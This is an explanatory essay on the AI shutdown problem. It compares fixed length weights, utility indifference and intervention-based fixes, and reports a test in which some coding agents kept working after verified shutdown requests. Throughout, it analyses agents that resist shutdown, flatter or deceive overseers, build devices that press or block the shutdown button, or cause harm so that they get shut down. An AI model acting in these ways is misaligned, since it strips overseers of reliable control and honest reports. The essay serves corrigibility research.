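# Should an agent update its expected shutdown time on evidence about its overseers?

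## Planning for a shutdown time that the agent cannot affect

The shutdown problem is how to design artificial agents that stop when their overseers tell them to, don't try to hasten or prevent that order, and otherwise do their work well. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave an early formal statement of it. It was meant as a small version of the larger problem of building a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals give a capable system some reason not to. This version has a shutdown button, and it also requires that any new agents the system builds obey the button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses the three requirements above.

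One proposed solution has the agent plan as if nothing it does can change when shutdown will come. The agent still has to weight each possible shutdown time in its plans, and its designers fix those weights in advance. While working, however, the agent sees evidence about when it will be shut down, such as a calendar entry, a message expressing worry, or a nearly spent budget, and it could use this evidence to revise the weights. Whether it should is hard to settle, because the agent's own conduct affects much of what it sees.

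### Why an ordinary agent resists

In the model used by Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a separate utility for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that if an action slightly lowers normal utility but makes a press less likely, such as deceiving the programmers, the agent prefers that action whenever the utility for shutting down is below a certain threshold. If the utility for shutting down is very high, the agent instead gives up normal utility to get the button pressed, and it might do something harmful on purpose to alarm the programmers into pressing it.

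Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes an agent that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip, and then the run ends with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it gets a further step and makes two more, for a total of three. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip, but the probabilities are swapped, so it ends with no paperclips with probability 0.1 and two with probability 0.9. The expected totals are 1.2 for allowing shutdown and 1.8 for resisting, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists.

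Current models sometimes fail at the simplest part of the problem, stopping when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded transcripts of coding agents at work and gave the models a way to check that a request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests on seven models, between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses did not comply, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. Some models checked the signature, got confirmation, and kept working anyway. Without the checking tool, the non-compliance rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 on the Terminal-Bench tasks rose from 0% to 23%, though not complying is easier to justify when a model can't tell a real request from a planted one.

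Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is wary of drawing large conclusions from tests like these. He notes that three leading models' apparent resistance in one earlier experiment vanished once researchers told them exactly how to comply. A more important limit here is that Biyani and colleagues start measuring when the request arrives, so their rates are little evidence of whether a model would act beforehand to prevent a request.

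### Averaging over lengths with fixed weights

Call the step at which overseers shut the agent down its shutdown time, or the length of its run. The length weights are numbers, one for each possible length, that sum to one. The design at issue scores each action like this:

score of action *a* = sum over lengths *l* of w(*l*) × E[value | *a*, *l*]

For each run length *l*, the agent calculates the value it expects from the action if the run has that length. It multiplies each value by the weight w(*l*) and adds up the results. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser does the same sum, except that it uses P(*l* | *a*), the probability of that length given the action, instead of w(*l*). The weights w(*l*) are agent-independent, meaning that they do not vary with what the agent does or plans to do.

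That is enough to reverse the paperclip result. Put any weight w on the short run and 1 − w on the long one. Allowing shutdown scores w × 1 + (1 − w) × 3, and resisting scores w × 0 + (1 − w) × 2. The difference is 1 in favour of allowing, whatever w is. Resisting came out ahead before only because it made the longer run more likely. Here the weights are the same for both options, so the only difference is the paperclip lost by resisting. The argument does require that resisting reduce what the agent achieves in a run of a given length. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, since time and computing power spent on resisting can't also go towards the goal.

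Thornley derives the rule from the agent's preferences. He proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, and proves that under some further conditions such agents choose as if they could not affect the distribution over lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) add that this distribution need not be uniform, because designers can set it by rescaling how much the agent values gains at each length. To make the agent treat one length as half as likely as another, designers train it to value an extra dollar at the first length the same as an extra 50 cents at the second.

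The agent's usefulness depends heavily on the choice of weights. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar scores 1 under any weights. Investing scores three times the weight on the longer run, so the agent invests only if that weight is above one third. The chance of early shutdown is 1%, so investing earns $2.97 on average. But if the designers had put a weight of 0.9 on the short run, the agent would still take the dollar.

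None of this requires the agent to believe anything false. It can know how likely each shutdown time is and how its actions would change the odds, because the weights are separate from those beliefs. Thornley counts this as an advantage over designs that plant a false belief, such as that shutdown is impossible, because the agent might learn the truth or distort its other beliefs to fit the false one. The agent can also keep updating on evidence about everything else in the formula. If it discovers that a supplier has gone bankrupt or that a piece of code is broken, its expected values at each length change in the usual way.

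Thorstad objects that this is how a bad tax-dodger reasons: either you will go to jail for not paying or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley's answer to cases of this form is that the reasoning is a mistake only because the taxpayer would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The agent doesn't prefer a long run to a short one, so it overlooks nothing that it cares about. This seems right as a defence of the agent's rationality, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's practical complaint. People often want a machine to keep going when it could do more good that way, and this one won't give up anything to do so.

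### Outliving a possible shutdown time

Fixed weights change during the run only because the agent rules out lengths that have already passed. Suppose it starts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on lengths of one, two and three steps. If the first step passes without a shutdown, the agent deletes the length of one and divides the remaining weights by their sum, 0.5, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio between these two weights is still 3 to 2.

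The update is harmless because choices depend only on those ratios. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove the general version in *Time Consistent Discounting*. They study agents that weight the reward at each future step, with weights that can change as the agent ages. An agent's plans stay the same over time, in every environment, exactly when its later weights are a constant multiple of its original ones. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) gives a plainer version, in which two future periods keep their relative importance as they come closer.

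Applying the theorem requires converting the weights on run lengths into weights on steps. A reward at a step counts only if the run gets that far, so a step's weight is the sum of the weights on all lengths that reach it. At the start, the three steps have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.2. After the agent survives the first step, steps two and three have weights 1 and 0.4. Both weights have doubled, so any plan that was best before is still best.

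Other ways of changing the weights can leave an agent with no reward at all. One of Lattimore and Hutter's agents cares only about the next two steps, and it can collect a reward now or wait a step for a slightly bigger one. It plans to wait once and then collect. But one step later its two-step window has moved forward, so it waits again for the same reason, and it never collects a reward.

Surviving gives an agent no reason to change its plans, even when survival is evidence about the risk of shutdown. Machine-learning researchers usually discount future reward at a constant rate, which assumes a known, constant risk of shutdown at each step. If the agent is unsure of the risk, each step it survives is evidence that the risk is low. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) reproduces a 1998 result of Sozou's: under one natural prior over the risk, the chance of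 surviving to time *t* is 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is the average risk under that prior. With *k* = 1, the chance of surviving the first unit of time is 1/2. An agent that survives it has a 2/3 chance of surviving the second, and then a 3/4 chance of surviving the third. The original curve already accounts for this growing confidence, so the agent only rescales the part that lies ahead. Restarting the curve at every step, which is a standard form of hyperbolic discounting, would fail Lattimore and Hutter's test.

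### What evidence about the overseers changes

Overseer evidence is anything the agent observes that bears on whether or when its overseers will shut it down. Except for the mere fact that the agent has survived so far, such evidence generally changes the ratios between the weights on the remaining shutdown times. After one step, the agent above has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on shutdown at the second and third steps. It can collect 1 now or wait for 3 at the last step. Waiting scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so it waits, as it planned to from the beginning. Then a message arrives about an early maintenance window, and the agent judges the message twice as likely if shutdown is coming at the second step as if it is coming at the third. Updating gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Waiting then scores only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the agent takes the 1.

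Changing course like this is fine if the message would have come whatever the agent did. But much of the evidence about overseers depends on the agent's behavior, because overseers read what the agent writes, look at its work, and respond.

Some of what overseers say is evidence about more than timing. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down is a credible warning that carrying on may end very badly, and that a sensible agent should treat it as one. A fixed-weight agent can respond to this warning by lowering the value it expects from a risky course of action at each length and picking a safer one. The request also makes it more likely that shutdown is close, but the agent's fixed weights don't reflect this.

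### The report case

A small example is enough to compare the rules. An agent has to send its overseers a report on its work. Its run will be either short, with a total value of 1, or long, with a total value of 3, and the starting weight on each is 0.5. The report will either reassure the overseers or alarm them. An honest report reassures them with probability 0.5 and a flattering one with probability 0.9, but writing the flattering report takes effort away from the work, which lowers the total value by 0.2 whether the run is short or long.

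| | Honest report | Flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reassurance | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value of a short run | 1 | 0.8 |
| Value of a long run | 3 | 2.8 |
| Score with fixed weights | 2.0 | 1.8 |

With fixed weights, honesty scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0 and flattery scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.8. Neither sum uses the top row of the table. Flattery would also score 0.2 lower under any other pair of fixed weights, whether or not reassured overseers let the agent run for longer.

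An agent that learns from its overseers puts a weight of 0.9 on the long run after reassurance and 0.1 after alarm. An honest report makes the two reactions equally likely, so the agent's learned weight averages 0.5. It starts with the same weight as the fixed-weight agent and differs only in updating that weight.

There are four main positions on how the agent should update on the overseers' reaction. It can ignore the reaction and keep its weights fixed, ruling out only the lengths it has already outlived. It can update fully, revising the weights on everything it sees, as it would ordinary beliefs. It can update partially, either by revising the weights only on evidence that its own actions can't influence or by moving them only some of the way. Or it can update counterfactually, revising the weights on the evidence it would have seen had it followed a fixed default policy, such as always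 sending the honest report.

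## How utility indifference rewards managing the news

Before anyone proposed fixed length weights, researchers tried to stop agents from caring about shutdown by compensating them for it. Under this approach, called utility indifference, the agent expects the same utility whether or not its overseers press the shutdown button. The compensation depends on an estimate of how well things will go given that nobody presses the button, and the agent can raise that estimate without making anything go better. The fixed-weight score similarly uses the value the agent expects given each run length.

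Armstrong (2010) made the original proposal in *Utility indifference*. He imagined somebody holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI that planned to defect would deal with the detonator first. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, a plan that left the detonator alone would be simpler and less likely to go wrong. Armstrong's method makes the explosion depend on a chance event and adjusts the AI's utility function so that the AI doesn't care how the event turns out. He groups possible worlds that share the same history up to the event. Within each group, he shifts the utilities of the worlds with one result so that their average matches the average for the other result. He recommended using a quantum measurement as the event, partly because nothing that happened beforehand would change its probability.

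### Paying the agent for a press

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to a button that the agent can influence. Their three-step model has an action, a possible press and a second action. Write *a* for the first action, UN for the agent's normal utility and US for its utility for shutting down. The compensated utility is:

U = UN, if nobody presses the button

U = US + f(*a*), if somebody does

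f(*a*) = E[UN | not pressed; *a*] − E[US | pressed; *a*]

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that after some first action the agent expects a normal utility of 8 if the button stays up and a shutdown utility of 3 if somebody presses it. The correction f is then 5, and a press is worth 3 + 5 = 8 on average, the same as no press. The probability of a press therefore makes no difference to the total, which is just

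expected U of *a* = E[UN | not pressed; *a*]

After a press, the agent's second action can't change the correction, so the agent maximises US and shuts down. Soares and colleagues prove that before a press, it chooses exactly as a maximiser of UN would if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button. It won't give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely.

An agent with utility indifference won't give up any normal utility to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose one version of the software stops the machines on a shutdown command and has a normal utility of 9. Another version ignores the command and has a normal utility of 10, but a shutdown utility of −100. The agent picks the second, because if somebody presses the button, the correction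 will cancel the −100 and bring the agent's utility up to 10. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a gambler who splits $100 between a red box and a blue box, then wins the contents of one of them on a coin toss. The casino has promised to top up the blue box to match the red one, so the gambler puts all $100 in the red box.

### The coin and the arm

The other flaw comes from the condition "not pressed". In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent will see the result of a fair coin toss at the same time as it sees whether anyone has pressed the button. Heads is worth 10 in normal utility and tails is worth nothing. The agent can watch, or it can build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

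If the agent watches, an unpressed button carries no information about the coin, so the score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads. The probability of heads given an unpressed button is then 1, and the score is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, so the agent builds the arm.

The coin is still fair. When it lands tails, as it does half the time, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and the correction credits the agent with the 10 it would have had after heads. The agent would build the arm even if doing so lowered its score by 4, because the remaining 6 is still more than it would score by watching.

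This is consistent with the proof that the agent never gives up anything to change the chance of a press. An arm that pressed the button at random half the time would score 5, the same as watching, so the agent wouldn't give up anything for it. It gives something up to link a press with tails. The agent is managing the news, which means arranging for bad news to coincide with one shutdown outcome and good news with the other.

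The effect gets stronger as the good outcome gets rarer. If we replace the coin with a lottery that has a one in a thousand chance of paying 1,000, watching scores 1, and an arm that presses the button on every losing ticket scores 1,000. An agent with that arm shuts itself down 99.9% of the time, and it will take wild gambles because it plans as if they can't fail.

Conversely, suppose a device already presses the button whenever the coin lands heads. An unpressed button now implies tails, so leaving the device in place scores 0 and removing it scores 5, and the agent removes it. Soares and colleagues worry most about the same incentive when people take the place of the device. UN is only the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and something that is very good news according to UN might make them press the button. The agent then has a reason to change the programmers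 so that they no longer react that way.

An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button can get its overseers to press it. It commits in advance to doing something destructive whenever it gets a disappointing result, so that they will shut it down in those cases. This is worse than building a robot arm to press the button, because the overseers press it in response to the harm the agent causes.

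### Evidence from acts and evidence from the button

The phrase "managing the news" comes from a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Lewis, who criticised evidential decision theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues noticed that their agent was doing something similar. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that it had done the act, while causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about.

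In Newcomb's problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it, a clear box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, evidential decision theory scores taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. But the contents are already settled, so taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor did. Taking one box is good news about the contents but has no effect on them. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* attributes to causal decision theorists the complaint that the evidential theory favours acts that bring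 good news even when they make the world worse. Defenders of taking one box reply that people who do so end up richer.

The coin case doesn't depend on who is right about this. As Thornley points out, an agent that follows causal decision theory can manage the news too, because it only has to condition on the shutdown outcome, not on its own act. The arm causes a press after tails, so an agent that works out the arm's effects correctly assigns probability 0.5 to heads with the button up and 0.5 to tails with the button down. If it then conditions on the button being up, only heads is left, and the arm scores 10 as before.

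Fixing the weight on a press also rewards managing the news. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, considers an agent that puts a weight of 0.75 on its normal utility given no press and 0.25 on its shutdown utility given a press, whatever the real chances are. If the shutdown utility is zero, watching the coin scores 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 and the arm scores 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. In Arbital's own example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. By committing to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, the agent can plan as though the chance were 25%. Thornley's fixed-weight agents condition on the length of the run, and he accepts that they also have some incentive to manage the news.

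### Intervening on the button

Conditioning on an unpressed button means asking what the world is probably like, given that the button wasn't pressed. Intervening means asking what would happen if something from outside held the button up regardless of the coin and the arm, so that the unpressed button is no evidence about the coin. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the usual notation for an intervention, do(...). Once the agent has built the arm, E[UN | not pressed] is 10, but E[UN | do(not pressed)] is only 5.

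Soares and colleagues suggested that reasoning of this kind might fix the problem, but they didn't work it out. Readers took up the suggestion in the comments on So8res (2014), in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, the forum post in which Nate Soares, under his username, announced the paper. After some exchanges with the commenters, he proposed this formula:

U = UN + E[US | do(pressed)], if nobody presses the button

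U = US + E[UN | do(not pressed)], if somebody does

The formula handles the building-site case. Software that ignores the shutdown command now scores 10 − 100 = −90 whether or not anyone presses the button, and software that obeys it scores 9 + 0 = 9, so the agent values being ready for shutdown even in worlds where it is never shut down.

Whether the compensation removes the incentive to build the arm depends on when the expectation is calculated. Assume the shutdown utility is zero. If the compensation uses what the agent knew before the toss, E[UN | do(not pressed)] is 5. With the arm in place, the agent gets 10 on heads, when the button isn't pressed, and 5 on tails, when it is. The average is 7.5, while watching scores 5, so the agent builds the arm. If the compensation instead holds the coin's actual result fixed, the agent gets 0 for a press after tails, the same as it would have got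 without the press. Both options then score 5.

| How the compensation works | Watch the coin | Arm that presses on tails | Device that presses on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on no press | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Intervene, using knowledge from before the toss | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Intervene, holding the coin's result fixed | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The 7.5 is compensation that has gone out of date. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives a casino version of this. A blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if tails. The casino puts $50 in a red box so that the two boxes are worth the same on average. The gambler gets the red box instead of the blue one if anyone presses a button. Then the attendant uncovers the coin, which shows tails, and the gambler wants the button pressed.

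So8res thought that the formula met all the paper's requirements, though he expected it to have some undesirable property that nobody had found yet. When he later wrote it out in full, he specified that the agent should calculate the expectation from its beliefs about the world before the observation. Read this way, the formula belongs in the middle row of the table and only halves the arm's advantage. Two commenters, Karl and lackofcheese, had already suggested versions that belong in the bottom row. In theirs, the compensation for a press is the highest normal utility that the agent could still have reached given what it observed. This is close to Armstrong's 2010 approach, which compared only worlds with the same history.

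The version by lackofcheese is also a fixed-weight rule. Its agent chooses its first action as if it will have to shut down with some fixed probability, regardless of what it observes. So8res noted that designers could rescale US instead of choosing this probability, much as they can with the length weights. But the scaling is hard to get right. As lackofcheese pointed out, decisions with a lot of normal utility at stake are both the most dangerous and the most likely to outweigh the value of staying easy to stop. For example, an agent that thinks it must take over the world to save it might decide that making its subagents stoppable isn't worth the risk of failure.

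### What intervening costs

In the same thread, Armstrong found a different flaw. Suppose that the programmers are going to press the button, and somebody offers the agent 2 units of normal utility if the button stays up, in exchange for 1 unit now. The agent is certain to lose 1 unit if it accepts. But it evaluates the deal under an intervention that holds the button up, where it would come out 1 unit ahead, so it accepts.

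So8res replied that the agent could treat the button's official status as separate from everything physical, including the sight of people pressing it, and intervene only on the status. It would then still expect people to press the button and would turn the deal down. But So8res conceded that the blackmailer could reword the deal to pay out on the official status, and the agent would then accept again. He could imagine making the agent act as if nobody could base a decision on the status, but called that "horribly hacky".

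Intervening on the button also discards true information about why it would be pressed. Arbital describes a related rule by Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah, which intervenes on the button but weights the pressed and unpressed cases by the real probability of a press. Arbital reports a suspicion that an agent following this rule might misbehave, because it ignores real correlations between the button and everything else and so might treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

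Suppose an agent runs a fleet of drones, and its overseers press the shutdown button mostly in storms. Storms are present 10% of the time, but 90% of presses come during one. The agent can give up 1 unit of utility to prepare the drones for an emergency landing in a storm, which prevents a loss of 5 if shutdown comes during one. If the agent plans for shutdown by conditioning on a press, it expects preparation to prevent a loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it prepares. If it plans by intervening on the press, the chance of a storm stays at 10%, so it expects preparation to prevent a loss of only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and doesn't prepare.

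Arbital lists as an open problem how to build an agent that switches goals when somebody presses a button, keeps the button working, and doesn't try to control it. A recent forum comment argues that utility indifference, plus a known tweak against managing the news, already solves the narrow problem of switching without an incentive to control the button. In the comment's example, Bob is crossing London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for each minute he arrives before midnight. If Alice presses a button, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral and his pay changes to compensate. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral when she presses it, he gets an extra £10. The calculation uses his actual position and the actual traffic, so a traffic jam gives him no reason to want Alice to press the button.

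This seems right about the incentive to control the button, and it agrees with the bottom row of the table. But whoever calculates the payment must know everything that could have triggered the press. If the calculation leaves out a traffic jam that an arm reacts to, the payment is out of date and the agent profits from the arm again. The comment allows for this by having the pay calculated afterwards by an actuary who knows everything that happened. The comment also says that Bob won't spend even one extra minute on a route that passes close to both places. He has no reason to prepare for the switch, just as the agent on the building site had no reason to write software that could stop the machines.

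### Indifference and sane bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that two natural requirements conflict however the designers set up the agent's utility. The first, weak indifference, requires the agent to prefer plan A to plan B if A has higher expected utility both given shutdown and given no shutdown. An agent that breaks this rule is sometimes willing to give up utility to change the odds of shutdown. The second requires the agent to make sane pure bets, which means that if two plans lead to the same probability of shutdown, it prefers the one with higher expected utility.

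The original proof uses a war between two countries and a courier whose visits change who wins. A commenter translated it into shutdown terms. In that version, the agent can either alarm or reassure its overseers, and it can either start a long project or do work that is easy to interrupt.

| Plan | Utility if not shut down | Utility if shut down | Probability of no shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
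| Alarm, long project | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alarm, interruptible work | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reassure, interruptible work | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reassure, long project | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

An agent that plans to alarm its overseers and do the long project will probably be shut down, so under sane betting it prefers to alarm them and do interruptible work instead. Under weak indifference, it would rather reassure them and do the interruptible work, which is better by 0.1 in both columns. Shutdown is then unlikely, so under sane betting it prefers to reassure them and do the long project. But under weak indifference, it would rather alarm them and do the long project, which is again better by 0.1 in both columns. This was its first plan, so its preferences are circular. The proof extends to any utility function that ranks at least two outcomes differently.

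Every design sacrifices something desirable. The agent of Soares and colleagues doesn't bet sensibly. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is. A fixed-weight agent also bets badly, though less drastically. It picks the first plan in the table if its weight on no shutdown is above 0.5, and the third if the weight is below 0.5. Either way, its expected utility is 0.1. An ordinary maximiser's is 0.8, but it will give up 0.1 in utility to change its chance of shutdown.

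The same commenter doubts that sane pure bets are desirable. An AI whose task is to raise human intelligence could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a button press is close to zero in both cases, so an agent following the sane-bets rule would choose the virus. The commenter prefers a rule that uses a fixed weighted sum of normal utility with the button held up and shutdown utility with the button held down. This rule doesn't seem to correspond to any utility function, and the commenter accepts that it must be irrational in some way. The virus still gives more normal utility with the button held up, so the agent avoids it only if the shutdown utility penalises its release heavily enough.

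## Keeping the weights fixed

The main argument for never updating on evidence about overseers is that if nothing an agent sees can change its length weights, it can't shift them by changing what it sees. Thank-you notes, complaints and maintenance notices, real or forged, all leave the weights where the designers set them.

The rule also means that designers don't have to teach the agent which ways of avoiding shutdown count as resistance. Deceiving the user counts and doing good work doesn't, but an agent can only tell the two apart if it knows a good deal about what people want. Thornley fears that training may fail to teach that. He offers his proposal as a third line of defence, for agents that turn out neither fully aligned with their users nor reliably averse to resisting shutdown. This is why so many of his examples feature an agent that cares only about paperclips.

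### No preference between runs of different lengths

Thornley starts from a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one complete possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" describes behaviour here. The agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y.

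Lacking a preference is different from rating two things equally. Someone torn between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be torn after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they would always take mint with chips over plain mint. If they had rated pistachio and plain mint equally, they would now choose the mint with chips. A POST agent still has no preference between runs of different lengths, however much either improves. If it merely rated a short run and a long run equally, it would start to care about shutdown as soon as either got a little better.

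Thorstad thinks an agent with fixed weights gives up too much. He describes an agent that collects coins on a grid, where pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five. An ordinary trained agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. A POST agent picks at random between the short and long runs, however many coins the long run adds.

Deployed agents would rarely face a choice that clean. Thornley expects a competent agent never to rule out any length, because an agent that updates in the standard way can't raise a probability from zero, whatever it sees later. Its options are then lotteries over the same set of lengths with different odds, and a POST agent can have firm preferences between these. This removes the random choosing but not all of Thorstad's loss, since the agent still won't give up anything now to make the longer run more likely.

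If the server in the ice cream shop offered to bias the wheel that decides your flavour for a dollar, and you had no preference between the flavours, you would keep the dollar. Thornley expects competent agents to behave the same way, partly because training would push them towards it. A robot that bribed a barista for the right-hand one of two identical cups of coffee would be wasting its user's money, and its trainers would correct it.

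Together with POST, this gives a condition he calls Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths. More exactly, if one option is at least as good as another at every length and better at some length, the agent picks it, whatever the odds of each length. In the report case, honesty is better at both lengths, so an agent that satisfies Neutrality picks it without using any weights.

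Neutrality does not settle choices where one option is better at one run length and worse at another, such as a choice between $1 now and $3 later. For these, the agent needs a rate of exchange between lengths. Suppose designers offer it two lotteries, each with an even chance of a one-step run and a two-step run. In the first, the one-step run earns $1 and the two-step run earns nothing. In the second, the one-step run earns nothing and the two-step run earns $1 at its second step. The designers train the agent to choose randomly between these lotteries, but to choose reliably whichever one is improved. The agent then gives a dollar the same weight at either length.

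Given such rates and two consistency conditions, Thornley proves a stronger result, Neutrality+. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up its expected utility at each length and picks the option with the largest total, ignoring how likely each length is. This total is the fixed-weight score from the first section, with the weights built into the utility scales.

### True beliefs that the weights ignore

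As before, the agent doesn't need any false beliefs. In the report case, it can know that flattery reassures its overseers nine times out of ten, and tell them so if they ask. It only acts as if it couldn't change the odds of each length.

This is a weaker pretence than some earlier designs needed. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists "effective disbelief" as one goal of such methods, where the agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. Utility indifference makes agents behave this way about shutdown, and Thornley points out that they would therefore make long-term investments even when shutdown is almost certain to come first. The designers of a neutral+ agent can avoid that by giving early shutdown a large weight.

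The agent also keeps using its beliefs about every other danger. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a specific signal, so getting hit by a car doesn't count. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road immediately, with an even chance of collecting 4 units or none, or wait for a gap and collect 3 for certain. The shutdown signal will come at the fifth step either way. Crossing yields 2 units on average and waiting yields 3, so the robot waits. It is less careful about actions that only bring shutdown closer, and will steal if stealing earns slightly more for every possible shutdown time.

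But the agent's beliefs about shutdown aren't entirely cut off from its choices. They return inside the value that it expects at each length. Let *s* stand for something the agent doesn't know and can't change, such as the result of a coin toss:

E[value | *a*, *l*] = sum over *s* of P(*s* | *a*, *l*) × value(*a*, *l*, *s*)

P(*s* | *a*, *l*) = P(*s*) × P(*l* | *a*, *s*) / P(*l* | *a*)

Fixed weights replace P(*l* | *a*) when the agent averages across lengths, but they don't change P(*l* | *a*, *s*), the chance of a length given both the action and the unknown state. If an action makes long runs more common after good luck than after bad, a long run becomes stronger evidence of good luck, which raises the value the agent expects from a long run.

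### A robot that acts on a coin toss

Thornley shows the problem with a case adapted from Soares and colleagues' coin-and-arm example. An agent will earn its user $1 at each of its first two steps. If a coin lands heads, the agent will run for a third step but earn nothing in it. If the coin lands tails, a third step would earn $3, but there is an 80% chance that the overseers shut the agent down before it. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after tails, which cuts the chance of shutdown to 20%.

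| Outcome | Total earned | Probability without the robot | Probability with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, three steps | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, two steps | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tails, three steps | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A two-step run earns $2 with or without the robot. A three-step run is worth (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5 without the robot and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = 3.33 with it. Because the robot makes three-step runs better and two-step runs no worse, Neutrality requires the agent to build it if it costs nothing.

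The weights matter if building the robot carries a utility penalty. With equal weights, not interfering scores 2.25 and building the robot scores 2.67 before the penalty, so the agent builds it as long as the penalty is less than about 0.42 at each length. In general, the limit is 0.83 times the weight on the longer run. Designers who want a patient agent will set that weight high, and at 0.9 the agent would accept a penalty of up to 0.75.

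The robot raises average earnings from $2.30 to $3.20, so the agent might be willing to pay for it only because it serves the user's interests. A device that adds nothing to earnings can test this. If the coin lands heads, the device has an 80% chance of shutting the agent down after the second step. The third step after heads would have earned nothing anyway, so average earnings stay at $2.30. But three-step runs now follow heads and tails equally often, so they are worth 3.5. With equal weights, the agent would pay up to 0.5 at each length for this device, which is more than it would pay for the robot. An ordinary maximiser of expected earnings would pay nothing for the device.

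### Committing in advance

Thornley accepts that his agents have this incentive but doubts that it will cause much trouble, mainly because it disappears once the agent has the news. Suppose the coin has landed tails and one step has passed. If the agent accepts the risk of shutdown, it will earn a further $1 in total if the run ends early and $4 if it doesn't. If it spends a dollar's worth of effort on resisting, those figures fall to $0 and $3. Resisting is worse at both lengths, so the agent doesn't resist, even though before the toss it would have built a robot to resist. It can manage the news only by committing itself, or something it controls, to a plan that it won't want to carry out later.

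This reversal breaks Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer an even chance of X or Z to an even chance of Y or Z. Agents that break it are vulnerable to "money pumps", series of trades that leave them worse off for certain. Thornley considers whether this might lead an agent to rewrite its own preferences so that it wants to resist after good news. He expects such a rewrite to be difficult and disadvantageous for the agent, and thinks developers can make it more so.

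The need for commitment is a real restriction, but probably a loose one for software. An agent that can schedule a script to run next week, or start a second agent with its own instructions, can already commit itself.

Thornley relies more on the fact that building a robot uses up resources, just as resisting does. If the robot costs $1 at the first step, building it scores 1 at the shorter length and 2.33 at the longer one, while not interfering scores 2 and 2.5. The robot adds at most 0.83 to the score before its price is subtracted, so a price of $1 is enough to deter the agent under any weights.

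That figure depends on the stakes. If a third step after tails earned $300 instead of $3, a three-step run would be worth $52 without the robot and about $135 with it. With equal weights, the agent would then pay up to $41.67 at each length. But a neutral agent won't pay anything merely to shift the odds of shutdown, however much the longer run would earn, so fixed weights always prevent this direct kind of resistance. They keep the agent from paying for a robot like this one only if it is expensive enough.

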